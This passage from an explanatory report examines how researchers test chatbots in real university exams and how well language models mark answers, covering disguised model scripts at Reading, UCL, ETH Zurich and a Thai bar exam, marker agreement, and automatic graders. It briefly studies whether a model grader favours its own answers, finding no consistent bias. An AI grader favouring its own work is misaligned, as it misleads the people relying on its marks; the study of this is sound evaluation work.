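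Training markers to recognise AI does not solve this. NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* describes a pilot in which 43 markers graded 944 scripts and flagged any they thought AI had written. Halfway through, they took a short training course. Afterwards they caught more of the AI scripts, except at the most elementary level, but they also wrongly flagged more students. The supposed hallmarks of AI writing also appeared in students' answers, especially weaker students'.

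It is safest if the markers don't know that a chatbot took part. Researchers have managed this at ETH Zurich, in London, at the University of Reading and in Thailand. It means disguising the chatbot's answers to some extent and not telling colleagues that they are marking them.

### Disguising the answers

Length is often the first clue that a chatbot wrote an answer. The exams at Reading had a 200-word limit for short answers, and GPT-4 tended to exceed any limit, so the researchers asked it for 160 words. Its essays were too short, so they asked for 2,000 words to get about 1,500, and told it to continue if it stopped early. These adjustments seem fair, because a student using a chatbot would have to correct the length too.

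A chatbot's style is harder to disguise without improving the answer. At ETH Zurich, Ding and colleagues deleted repeated questions, surplus headings and passages that read like thinking aloud, and they turned most bullet points into paragraphs. After the marking, they told the graders which solutions came from a model. One grader had been suspicious while marking. The others said that even then they could not see a difference between the models' solutions and the students'.

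Such edits can unfairly raise the model's mark, for example by deleting a passage of thinking aloud that contains a mistake. It is therefore sensible to publish the original answers beside the edited ones. Researchers can also ask for a suitable style in the prompt, as the Thai researchers did when they requested flowing legal prose like that of a handwritten student answer. This treats every answer alike and avoids editing decisions afterwards, but the instruction may also change the content. The Maryland law professors' plan to have the model make occasional spelling mistakes carries the same risk.

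The researcher should leave in some clues that a chatbot wrote the answer. When markers at Reading suspected AI, they mentioned obscure literature from outside the course and references that did not seem to exist. An invented reference is a fault in the answer, so a marker should be able to penalise it. The researcher should also avoid submitting too many scripts from the same model, because markers may notice the resemblance. AI answers made up only about 5% of the scripts in each Reading exam, compared with a third in the Open University exercise.

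If the students wrote by hand, markers can immediately tell that a typed script came from the chatbot. Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, avoided this problem at University College London by copying out ChatGPT's answers by hand. They collected five answers to each of the 33 questions in eight first-year exams and wrote the 165 answers into 40 scripts during the exam period. They then scanned the scripts and uploaded them to the platform used to mark the students' work. As far as the researchers know, the markers were unaware of the extra scripts when they began. ChatGPT averaged 71.1 out of 100, and the 128 students who took all eight exams averaged 69.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

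Copying is slow and can introduce errors. A copier who misses a minus sign lowers the model's mark, and one who knows the mathematics may correct a slip without noticing. A second person should check each copy against the original, and several people should share the copying if the class is small enough for a marker to recognise the handwriting. Sketches are also difficult to copy fairly. Two of the London questions asked for one, and ChatGPT gave written instructions for drawing it. If the copier draws the sketch, part of the work is no longer the model's, but written instructions would look odd to a marker if every student drew a curve.

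The researcher could instead type up the students' answers, so that professors can't tell the two groups apart by handwriting. With more than a hundred students, this is far more work than copying out a few of the chatbot's scripts, though a random sample of student scripts may be enough. Professors would also have to mark the answers a second time, outside the real exam.

### Is it acceptable not to tell the markers?

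Not telling professors that a chatbot wrote some of the answers is a mild deception, and it gives them extra marking they did not agree to. The main argument for doing so is that professors who know about the chatbot may mark differently, so asking them first could bias the results.

Ding and colleagues told the graders at ETH Zurich about the study after the marking and asked for permission to use the results, and all of them agreed. In London, a research ethics committee approved the study, and the head of department approved the additional marking. At Reading, the university's ethics lead classed the study as quality assurance, which did not need a full ethics application, and several senior managers authorised it. The markers there did not give consent, but they learned about the study in two meetings afterwards and were supportive. In Thailand, the examiners agreed to share their marks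 and comments and received their usual fee, but they did not know that language models were among the candidates.

Asking markers for permission afterwards gives them the most control, because they can still keep their marks out of the study. But their choice is not completely free when the person asking is senior to them. A department could also announce at the start of the year that researchers may add scripts to some exams. That would give markers a chance to object, but it might make them suspicious all year.

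The experiment also affects students, even though they are not its direct subjects. Extra scripts can delay their results or tire their markers, so Reading paid additional markers to cover the work. If the exam is graded on a curve, the examiner also has to remove the added scripts before setting the grade boundaries, as the Minnesota law professors did. Someone outside the marking team should keep a list of the added scripts so that the university does not open an investigation if a marker reports one for misconduct.

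### The exams at Reading

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues added GPT-4's answers to those of real students in five psychology exams at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. The university created accounts for 33 invented students, and two of the researchers used them to submit GPT-4's answers on the day of each exam. The real students took the exams at home, with access to their notes and the internet, and may have used chatbots themselves.

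| Exam | Format | Student submissions | GPT-4 submissions | GPT-4 submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Four short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 |
| First year, module 2 | Four short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 |
| Second year, module 1 | Four short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, module 2 | One essay | 250 | 14 | 0 |
| Third year | One essay | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,134 | 63 | 4 |

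The researchers submitted the answers with almost no changes. They removed reference lists, which the exam did not require, and joined the parts of essays that GPT-4 had written in stages. To get several answers to one question, they pressed "regenerate" and kept every answer.

The markers followed the university's normal procedure. If an exam had several markers, they first held a calibration session to grade the same few scripts, compare their grades and agree on a standard. Each script then had one marker. Afterwards, a moderator checked the quality of the marking by looking at the overall level of the grades and reading a random selection of scripts, along with every script that had failed or that a marker had flagged. The moderator did not mark the scripts again.

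Markers flagged only four of the 63 GPT-4 submissions (6%) for any kind of misconduct or poor practice, and only two of those flags mentioned AI. This system therefore rarely caught unedited chatbot answers in 2023, but the flag rate does not quite measure whether markers could recognise them, because a marker may have had doubts without reporting them. To judge how well markers can tell chatbot answers from students' answers, one would also need to know how often they flagged real students. If they flagged 6% of those as well, a flag would not help to tell the two apart.

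GPT-4's marks were on average just over half a degree classification higher than the students'. A classification at Reading spans ten percentage points, so the lead was a little more than five points. In one first-year module it was nearly a whole classification. Across the modules, GPT-4's median mark was higher than the median of a randomly drawn group of students of the same size 83.4% of the time. The exception was the third-year essay, where GPT-4's marks were towards the bottom of the class, but three essays are too few to conclude that it struggles with advanced work.

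Scarfe and colleagues left the four flagged submissions out of their plots of the marks, which makes GPT-4 look better than it was if those four had low marks. The effect is probably small because the comparison uses medians. In the module with two flagged submissions, removing the two lowest of 16 marks would move the median up by only one place in the ranking. Still, it would have been better to report the results with and without the flagged submissions, since they belong in any estimate of how good GPT-4's answers were. They matter even more to an estimate of how a cheating student would do, because that student might get no mark at all.

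The marking scale also affects the size of the lead. Markers at Reading choose from fixed marks, including 62, 65, 68, 72, 75, 85, 95 and 100. An answer slightly better than a 68 therefore earns 72, and one slightly better than a 75 earns 85. Near the top of the scale, where GPT-4 did well, a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in marks.

### Eight models in a Thai bar exam

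*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports on a mock version of the Thai bar exam, the country's qualifying exam for lawyers. It was taken by 42 law students and legal practitioners and by eight language models. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three new questions on partnership and company law, with reference answers. The human candidates had three hours and wrote by hand without electronic aids. Each model answered every question once, without tools. The researchers had the models' answers copied into the same kind of booklet the human candidates used, then shuffled all the booklets together.

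Each question was worth 10 marks, and the usual pass mark for three questions is 15 out of 30. Examiner A marked all 50 answers to question 1, examiner B marked all the answers to question 2, and examiner C marked all the answers to question 3.

| Examinee | Question 1 (examiner A) | Question 2 (examiner B) | Question 3 (examiner C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
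| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Average of the eight models | 3.00 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 13.12 |
| Average of the 42 people | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |

The eight models averaged about one mark more than the people, but the models' scores ranged from 8 to 20, so their average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. The best person scored 21, one mark more than the two best models.

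The paper contains a mistake that changes one of its conclusions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that two of the eight models (25%) reached the pass mark, compared with 15 of the 42 people (35.7%), which would mean the models passed less often. But their table shows that a third model, GPT-5.4 Pro, also passed, with 16 marks when 15 were needed. That raises the models' pass rate to 37.5%, slightly higher than the people's. With only eight models, each one counts for 12.5 percentage points, so neither version is good evidence of a real difference.

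Having one examiner per question also makes low marks hard to interpret. Both groups did worse on question 1 than on question 2, and the models' average was particularly low. Question 1 may have been harder, or examiner A may have been stricter. The marks don't show which, because no one else marked all the answers to question 1.

Strictness that affects everyone equally does not change the gap between the two averages, but it can change the pass rates. If a more lenient examiner had added one mark to every answer to question 1, no more models would have passed, because the best failing model had a total of 12. But any of the 42 people with a total of 14 would have passed, and the people might then have been ahead again.

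### Three examiners, the same fifteen answers

In the second phase, all three examiners marked the answers of five examinees, one of them Claude 4.6 Opus. This gave three marks for each of 15 answers. The examiners used the same rubric and reference answers and did not see one another's marks. The researchers held no calibration session because they wanted to measure how much examiners normally disagree.

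They summarised the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares two kinds of difference. The observed disagreement, D_o, is the average squared difference between two examiners' marks for the same answer. The expected disagreement, D_e, is the average squared difference between any two marks in the whole set, whichever answers they belong to. Alpha is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

The measure of agreement equals 1 if the examiners always agree. It is about 0 if their marks for the same answer differ as much as marks picked at random, and below 0 if they differ even more.

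Alpha depends on how varied the answers are as well as on how closely the markers agree. Suppose two markers give three answers the marks 2 and 3, 5 and 5, and 8 and 7. They are never more than one mark apart, and alpha is 0.94. If they instead give 5 and 6, 6 and 6, and 7 and 6, the gaps are the same, but alpha is only 0.17 because the answers hardly differ in quality. A low alpha does not always mean careless marking, so researchers should also report the typical gap between the markers.

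For the Thai examiners, the observed disagreement was 5.97 and the expected disagreement was 9.31, so alpha was 1 − 5.97/9.31, or 0.36. That is low, but the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 15 answers (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.71). Three answers to question 2 accounted for most of the disagreement (72% of the total squared difference). For the other twelve answers, alpha was 0.73.

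In Question 2, a company has replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette has not yet published it. In the first part, two former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The seller can demand payment from the company, because Section 1023/1 of the Thai code protects a seller who acts in good faith. The three disputed answers reached the right conclusion, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues say they did not name that section. The table shows the marks given by the examiners and by three language models that the researchers used as automatic graders.

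| Disputed answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Under the rubric, an answer with a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 marks if the reasoning is unusable, 2 to 5 if it is somewhat acceptable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable, 7 to 8 if it is good and 9 to 10 if it is very good. The rubric has no rule for an answer that leaves out the decisive section. Examiner A said the first answer omitted it and deserved minimal credit, but Examiner B considered the section implicit in the reasoning. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings legitimate and conclude that the rubric caused the disagreement.

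This explains much of the disagreement well, but probably not all of it. The missing section matters only to the first half of the question. The reference answer gives each half five marks, and under the rubric, examiners should assess separate issues separately. The first disputed answer also reached the right conclusion in the second half, so the omission alone hardly justifies a total of 1. On the second disputed answer, the graders disagreed about what it contained as well as how many marks it deserved. Examiner A commented that the candidate had reached the right conclusion by a wrong route. Claude credited the answer with relying on Section 1023/1, while Gemini noted that the section was missing.

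The researchers also gave the 15 answers to 26 automatic graders, including these three. None of the 26 consistently marked as strictly as examiner A. On the disputed answers, 22 averaged at least 5 marks, closer to examiners B and C than to A, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, with an average of 2.33, but it gave one of those answers 5.5.

The three graders in the table agreed with one another much more than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77. This does not make their marks more correct, because graders can agree closely on a reading that a qualified examiner rejects. Three examiners are also too few to show that A's reading is unusual, since a fourth who sided with A would have split the panel evenly.

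The disagreement also matters for the first phase, because only examiner B marked question 2 there. GPT-5.4 Pro passed with 2, 7 and 7 marks. If its answer to question 2 had the same omission and examiner A had given it 1 mark instead of 7, its total would have been 10, a clear fail.

Fifteen law essays are too few to show how often academics disagree in general. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point to a larger experiment from 2014, when the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 research papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, which shows that expertise alone does not produce agreement. Exam markers should agree more often, since they have a rubric and a reference answer, while a conference has to make many close decisions about which papers to accept.

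### What double marking, calibration and adjudication repair

In double marking, two people mark each answer independently, which reduces the effect of chance, such as a marker being tired or overlooking a line. If each marker's random errors have a standard deviation of 6 marks, the error in the average of their two marks has a standard deviation of about 4.2. Double marking also shows how much the markers disagree. If each marker sees answers to several questions, double marking helps to show whether low marks are due to a strict marker or a hard question.

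Averaging does not help when two examiners apply different rules. Examiner A's 1 and examiner C's 8 average to 4.5, the mark for a correct conclusion with somewhat acceptable reasoning, which neither examiner thought described the answer.

Calibration works better against differences in strictness, because the markers agree on a common standard before they start. If the Thai examiners had discussed one of the disputed answers beforehand, they would probably have noticed the gap in the rubric. But calibration can resolve only the problems that come up in the practice scripts, and a language model may make mistakes that students rarely make. In the London mathematics study, ChatGPT scored only 53.8 on the integration exam, against the students' 66.8, mainly because it relied on results that students usually learn in their third year. Examiners should decide in advance whether an answer may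 use such results without proving them.

The marking scheme at ETH Zurich had a similar gap. GPT-4o made claims without justifying them in seven of the eight exercises, but the scheme had no penalty for this, so the graders did not always deduct marks. This was not unfair, because the same scheme applied to students, but a score under such a scheme is weak evidence of how rigorous the model's proofs are. Whoever writes the rubric can look for gaps like this by trying the rubric on a model's answers to a past paper, without telling the markers why.

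In adjudication, the markers discuss any answer whose two marks are far apart, or a third person decides. This is the best remedy for disputes like the one over Section 1023/1, where someone has to choose a rule. It depends on double marking, because otherwise nobody would know there was a dispute. Moderation like that used at Reading takes less work, but it would probably miss a single generous mark on a script that passed. Moderators also check failing scripts more closely than good ones, so they would have checked most of GPT-4's high marks only if the random selection included them.

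If there is money for only some double marking, the researcher should include a random sample of student scripts along with the model's, without telling the second marker which are which. Checking the model's scripts more carefully than the students' would undo part of the benefit of blind marking. It is also better to decide in advance how large a gap between two marks will lead to adjudication. If the adjudicator settles on a new rule, the markers have to go back and apply it to every answer to that question, including those that only one person marked.

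## Can a language model do the marking instead?

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave 33,904 answers to the open questions at EPFL. The teachers who marked some of them took about five minutes per answer, so marking every answer would have taken more than 2,800 hours. Borges and colleagues therefore left most of the marking to GPT-4. Researchers need to know how far an automatic grader's marks differ from professors' marks before relying on it.

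### What an automatic grader receives

Dinh and colleagues' prompt for the Karlsruhe exams tells the model that it is a university professor. It then gives the question, the examinee's answer, the reference answer, the maximum score and sometimes one or two answers that an expert has already marked. The model has to give its reasons and then a mark, each between fixed labels, so that a program can find the mark. Other researchers add a rubric.

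The marks depend heavily on the model. Without a reference answer or marked examples, Mixtral gave full marks to 67.6% of the answers, and the experts agreed with fewer than one in five of those marks. GPT-4V gave full marks to only 15.1%.

Giving the model a reference answer, such as a professor's solution sheet, usually makes its marking more accurate, but a sheet with an error can make it less accurate than having no sheet. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five recent models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Without a reference answer, the average of the five models' marks typically differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available points. A correct reference answer reduced the error to 8.3%. A deliberately wrong one, for example with a number ten times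 too large, raised the error to 31.6%.

Marked examples show the model how strict to be, but it may copy the marks in them. When Dinh and colleagues supplied one marked answer to the same question and no reference answer, GPT-4V and Mixtral repeated the example's mark 25% of the time. They did so less often when given a second example or a reference answer.

### Same order, same level, same decision

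Correlation shows whether an automatic grader and a professor rank the answers similarly. Average error shows whether they mark at the same level, and agreement near the pass mark shows whether they make the same pass-or-fail decisions. A grader can do perfectly on one of these measures and badly on another, as in this invented example with a pass mark of 50.

| | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 | Script 4 | Script 5 | Average |
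|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 34 | 44 | 54 | 64 | 74 | 54 |
| Grader A | 44 | 54 | 64 | 74 | 84 | 64 |
| Grader B | 74 | 64 | 54 | 44 | 34 | 54 |

Grader A's marks have a correlation of 1 with the professor's, but each is 10 points too high, so script 2 passes when it should fail. Grader B matches the professor's average mark and number of passes, but it ranks the scripts in reverse order and gets four of the five pass/fail decisions wrong.

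Grader B's average error is zero if errors in opposite directions cancel out, but 24 points if only their size counts. Below, "average gap" means the first measure and "typical error" means the second.

Which test matters most depends on the purpose. Correlation may be enough for ranking several models, but comparing a model with the students' average requires the grader's marks to be close to the professors' on average. For a claim that the model passed, the grader must be accurate on scripts near the pass mark. If 90 of 100 scripts are more than 10 points from the pass mark, a grader that is often 10 points out, but never more, will still pass or fail those 90 correctly. It can therefore reach 90% agreement with the professors even if it gets the other ten wrong.

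### Why whole exams correlate better than questions

GPT-4V's marks for whole exams had a correlation of up to 0.948 with the Karlsruhe lecturers' marks. This was the highest result from 42 combinations of grader, examples and reference answer, but choosing the highest made little difference, because all 14 combinations with GPT-4V reached at least 0.886. On single questions, GPT-4V's correlations were only about 0.7.

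Totals correlate more strongly partly because errors cancel. A grader that is too generous on one question and too harsh on the next may come close to the right total. Real differences between examinees also add up, because a strong examinee does well on most questions.

Suppose an exam has 15 questions, and on each one the grader's random errors vary as much as the professor's marks do. The grader's marks then correlate with the professor's at 0.71 on a single question. If examinees' marks on any two questions correlate at 0.3, the grader's and professor's totals correlate at 0.92. But if marks on different questions were uncorrelated, the totals would correlate at only 0.71, because the differences between examinees would cancel as much as the errors do.

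The high correlation for whole exams is therefore partly due to the choice of examinees. The lecturers' averages for the seven models ranged from 21.5% to 59.4%, and a rough grader can tell such different models apart. GPT-4V's marks can still be wrong for a particular model. It gave Qwen an average of 42.0%, compared with the lecturers' 35.4%, and put Qwen ahead of Mixtral, which the lecturers had ranked higher. Its averages for Claude 3 Opus and for itself were within two points of the lecturers'.

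### A small average gap at EPFL

Borges and colleagues asked 28 experts from the teaching staff of 11 courses to check GPT-4's marking on 933 questions. Each question had four answers, two from GPT-4 and two from GPT-3.5, making 3,732 in total. The experts did not know which model or prompt had produced an answer.

GPT-4's marks were on average only 2.75 points higher than the experts', but in individual courses the two differed by an average of 8.5 points and by as much as 26. In software engineering, GPT-4's marks were 18 to 25 points higher than the experts', depending on which model and prompt produced the answers. In a course on the mathematics of data, GPT-4 gave its own answers from the "fixed stages" prompt 68.9%, while the experts gave them 94.5%, but it marked its "reasoning first" answers 13 points higher than the experts did.

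On a four-grade scale, GPT-4 gave the same grade as the experts less than half the time. It avoided the highest and lowest grades, and marked 74% of the answers that experts called incorrect as "mostly incorrect". Avoiding the extremes raised the marks of bad answers and lowered those of good ones, so the average changed little.

An average gap of 2.75 points is acceptable for describing the whole question bank, but much less reassuring for counting the courses GPT-4 would pass, because a 20-point error can easily turn a fail into a pass.

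### Law exams, essays and programs

Results from newer graders depend heavily on the subject and the test. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2025) compared language models with professors on student exams in four subjects at leading American law schools. With a detailed rubric, the correlation between the models' grades and the professors' reached 0.93. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the models sometimes agreed with a professor almost as closely as a professor regrading the same exams later would. This is a high standard, because two different professors would probably agree less.

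Correlation is a suitable measure for law schools that grade on a curve, since only the order of the marks affects the grades. But even with the highest correlation, 0.93, a prediction of the professor's mark from the grader's mark would typically be off by about 4 points in a class whose marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. Correlation also doesn't show whether the professor and the grader would pass the same scripts under a fixed standard.

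The evidence on essays is much less favourable. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a study from May 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays by 125 students. The models matched the official degree class 63% of the time for essays from Cambridge, 53% for Nottingham and 35% for Manchester Metropolitan.

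The Cambridge marks covered the narrowest range, which makes the right class easier to guess, so these percentages do not show that the models understood the Cambridge essays best. If 60% of a group's essays earn a 2:1, a grader that gives every essay a 2:1 is right 60% of the time. The researchers also used 153 of the essays to choose the prompts and then included those essays in the results, which may have raised the percentages slightly. The study checked the models against the official marks, so its percentages would be more informative alongside how often a second examiner, marking independently, chose the same class.

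All three models gave several points too few to an essay worth 75 and several too many to one worth 50, so they were least accurate for the best and worst work. They also gave higher marks for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* found that ChatGPT's marks for 50 bioscience essays were also less spread out than the human ones. Its overall marks were often close to the human ones but could be far off for a particular essay.

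Essays also show why a small typical error can mislead. At Durham, five human markers each graded scripts of five short physics essays, some of them written by AI. Their marks differed by 6.84 points on average, and their rankings of the scripts were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.05. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the automatic graders marked examples, the graders learned roughly what marks to expect, and the average of their marks came within 3.2 points of the human average. But the ranking based on that average still had almost nothing in common with the humans' ranking. Since the human markers did not agree on the ranking either, the study can't show whether the graders recognised good essays.

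On programming exams, a change to the prompt could ruin the marking. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as graders on a computer vision exam with 570 students and a machine learning exam with 1,038. Two people had marked every script. The researchers added an instruction telling the models to be harsh, award the lowest defensible mark for faulty work, and never give partial credit to a program that did not run correctly.

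On the computer vision exam, this pushed 14 of 17 open models (models anyone can download and run) to a typical error of at least 8 marks out of 35, about three times the difference between the two human graders. Three of them gave almost every student zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is not open, was less sensitive, and its error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks. Mistral-Small still failed almost completely when the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the two rules on withholding credit, so the harsh tone was not the main cause.

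On the machine learning exam, the same instruction made ten of the open models worse and seven better. Most of those seven had been too generous, so marking more harshly corrected part of that error. A researcher who tested only those seven might have recommended the instruction.

Training can make models less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from both exams. After training, each model agreed with the human graders at least about as well as the humans agreed with each other on answers from students outside the training set. The strict instruction then changed the models' typical error by at most 0.32 marks. Researchers with too few marked answers for training should at least try several reasonable wordings of the prompt before the real marking.

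### Comparing grader error with human disagreement

On the computer vision exam, the best automatic grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a typical error of 1.64 marks, while the two human graders differed by 2.61. These figures are not quite comparable because the model's error was measured against the average of two people's marks, while the human graders were compared with each other. Averaging reduces random error, as in double marking, so the average is easier to match than one person's marks.

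Suppose all graders are equally good and make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 mark. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, while the difference between a third grader and the average of the first two has one of √1.5, or 1.22. A third human would appear 13% more accurate despite being no better. On this exam, that lowers the target for an automatic grader from 2.61 marks to about 2.26.

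Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a fairer test. If A is the automatic grader's mark for a script and G₁ and G₂ are the two human marks, they calculate

d = ½(|A − G₁| + |A − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|.

If the humans give a script 20 and 24 and the automatic grader gives it 23, the grader differs from them by 3 marks and 1 mark, an average of 2. The humans differ by 4, so d is 2 − 4 = −2. A negative average d over all the scripts means the automatic grader disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other.

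Gemini 3 Flash passed this test, with an average d of −0.54 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.36). GPT-5.5's typical error of 2.43 had also seemed smaller than a human grader's, but its average d was +0.19 (−0.02 to 0.41), so the test found no clear difference between the two. Claude Opus 5 was worse than a human grader, at +1.13. A good result means only that the model is consistent with the human graders, who may share a mistake.

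The Durham comparison on school and textbook questions errs in the other direction. Yeadon and colleagues put the typical human error at 5.1% of the available points, but they measured each marker against a majority vote that included that marker's own vote. If three people give 2, 2 and 1, the majority mark is 2 and the average human error is a third of a mark, although two of the markers differ by two thirds of a mark on average. The model graders' error of 8.3% therefore does not show that they were less reliable than a human marker.

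### Marking answers written by models

The law, Cambridge and computer science studies tested graders on students' answers. Their results may not carry over to a chatbot's answers, which tend to be longer and more fluent. A grader that rewards length and vocabulary may overrate a chatbot, but one that avoids high marks may underrate it if the answers are excellent. To find out which effect is stronger, professors would have to mark some of the chatbot's answers too.

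The studies in Karlsruhe, at EPFL and in Poland used language models as markers, as did part of the Durham study. In Durham, lecturers marked GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to 771 university exam questions they had set. Five newer models then marked the same answers without reference answers. The models' typical errors were 20% to 25% of the available points, and their rankings correlated with the lecturers' at 0.61 to 0.69. Yeadon and colleagues warn that answers from other language models may be easier for a model to mark than students' answers, so models may mark student work less accurately than these figures suggest.

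The worst result comes from the written part of the Polish exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which has a pass mark of 50. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Examinee | Examining committee | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o passed all three scripts that the committee failed. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave each script 0 of 30 points and GPT-4o gave each 28. Three answers to one case are too few to tell how often this happens, but they show that official criteria and a reference solution don't guarantee sensible marks.

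An automatic grader may also favour its own answers. In Karlsruhe, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude 3 Opus when it had no reference answers. The lecturers put Claude first, but by only 1.2 points, so this is weak evidence of favouritism. Dinh and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4V struggled to mark a stronger examinee.

The EPFL results allow a better test because GPT-4 marked both its own answers and GPT-3.5's. The table shows how many points higher GPT-4's marks were than the experts'.

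| Prompt for the answers | GPT-4's answers | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | +7.4 | +2.5 |
| Fixed stages | −0.6 | +1.7 |
| Average | +3.4 | +2.1 |

GPT-4 favoured its own answers under one prompt but not the other. The overall difference of 1.3 points is small compared with the gaps between courses. In Poland, GPT-4o gave its highest mark to Claude rather than to GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

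These studies therefore do not establish a consistent bias, but using a grader from a different company is an easy precaution. Adding more graders helps less than it might seem because they can miss the same thing. Nearly all the Thai automatic graders, for example, missed the strictest examiner's reading.

### Correcting the average

Researchers can keep most of the savings from automatic marking if professors check some of the answers. Suppose a model has written 500 answers, and the automatic grader gives them an average of 70%. Professors mark 100 of them, chosen at random, and average 63%. The grader averaged 67% on the same 100, so it runs 4 points too high. The corrected estimate for all 500 answers is

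70 − (67 − 63) = 66%.

The professors' average of 63% is also a valid estimate, but less precise. The grader gave these 100 answers a lower average mark than the full set, which suggests that they happened to be slightly worse than the rest. The correction adjusts for this.

The automatic grader adds more precision when the differences between its marks and the professors' vary less. Suppose the professors' marks have a standard deviation of 25 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 12. The professors' 100 marks alone would give a margin of error of about 4 points, while the corrected estimate would have a margin of about 2. If the differences varied as much as the professors' marks, the automatic grader would add no precision.

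The correction is valid only if the 100 answers are a random sample of the 500. If professors check only the easy questions, or only the answers that look doubtful, the 4 points may not apply to the rest. The grader's model version, prompt and reference answers must also stay the same throughout. The professors should mark without seeing the grader's marks, because seeing them might influence their own marks and make the gap look smaller than it is.

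A correction from one set of answers should not be applied to another, because the EPFL results show that the gap can change a lot between courses and even between prompts. If the professors had instead checked 100 students' answers and found the grader 4 points too generous, they would have corrected the model's average to 66%. If the grader was 9 points too generous to the model, the true average would be 61%. ai@cam's *AI in university assessment*, the official summary of the Cambridge study, likewise advises universities to test graders on their own material and keep checking them.

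The correction also applies only to the overall average. Suppose the grader is 1 point too generous on 400 physics answers and 16 points too generous on 100 programming answers. The average gap is still 4 points, so 66% is right for the whole set, but subtracting 4 from each subject's average would leave the physics average 3 points too low and the programming average 12 points too high. If the researcher wants a result for each subject, professors need to check a random selection of answers from each.

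For the same reason, subtracting 4 points from every script does not give a reliable pass rate. In Poland, GPT-4o's marks averaged about 63 points too high. Subtracting 63 from each would correct the average, but Bielik would receive 22 points instead of 8, and Claude would come first instead of second. To decide which scripts pass, professors should mark every script with an automatic total near the pass mark, plus a random selection of the others in case the grader made a large mistake. The scripts near the pass mark are not a random selection, so the researcher should leave these extra marks out when calculating the average correction.

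## When is it fair to say that the model beat the students?

Whether the model beat the students depends on which students it is compared with, whether they did the work themselves, and how their conditions differed from the model's.

For the same exam, a researcher can compare the model with the average mark of everyone who enrolled, everyone who turned up, or only those who passed, and this choice can reverse the result. In the invented class of 20 described earlier, a model with 58 marks beat 17 students but none of the three who passed.

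For most purposes, the best baseline is everyone who took the exam for the first time. This excludes students who were absent, since they produced no work to compare, but includes those who failed, since leaving them out makes the class look stronger than it was. It also excludes students repeating the exam. They have had more practice, but strong students rarely need a second attempt, so a large number of repeaters can lower the baseline a great deal. The effect of repeaters was the main issue in a dispute over the American bar exam.

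### GPT-4 and the "90th percentile"

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270.

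The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, so the claim relied on a chart from the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, above 90% of candidates. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, as Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

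| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

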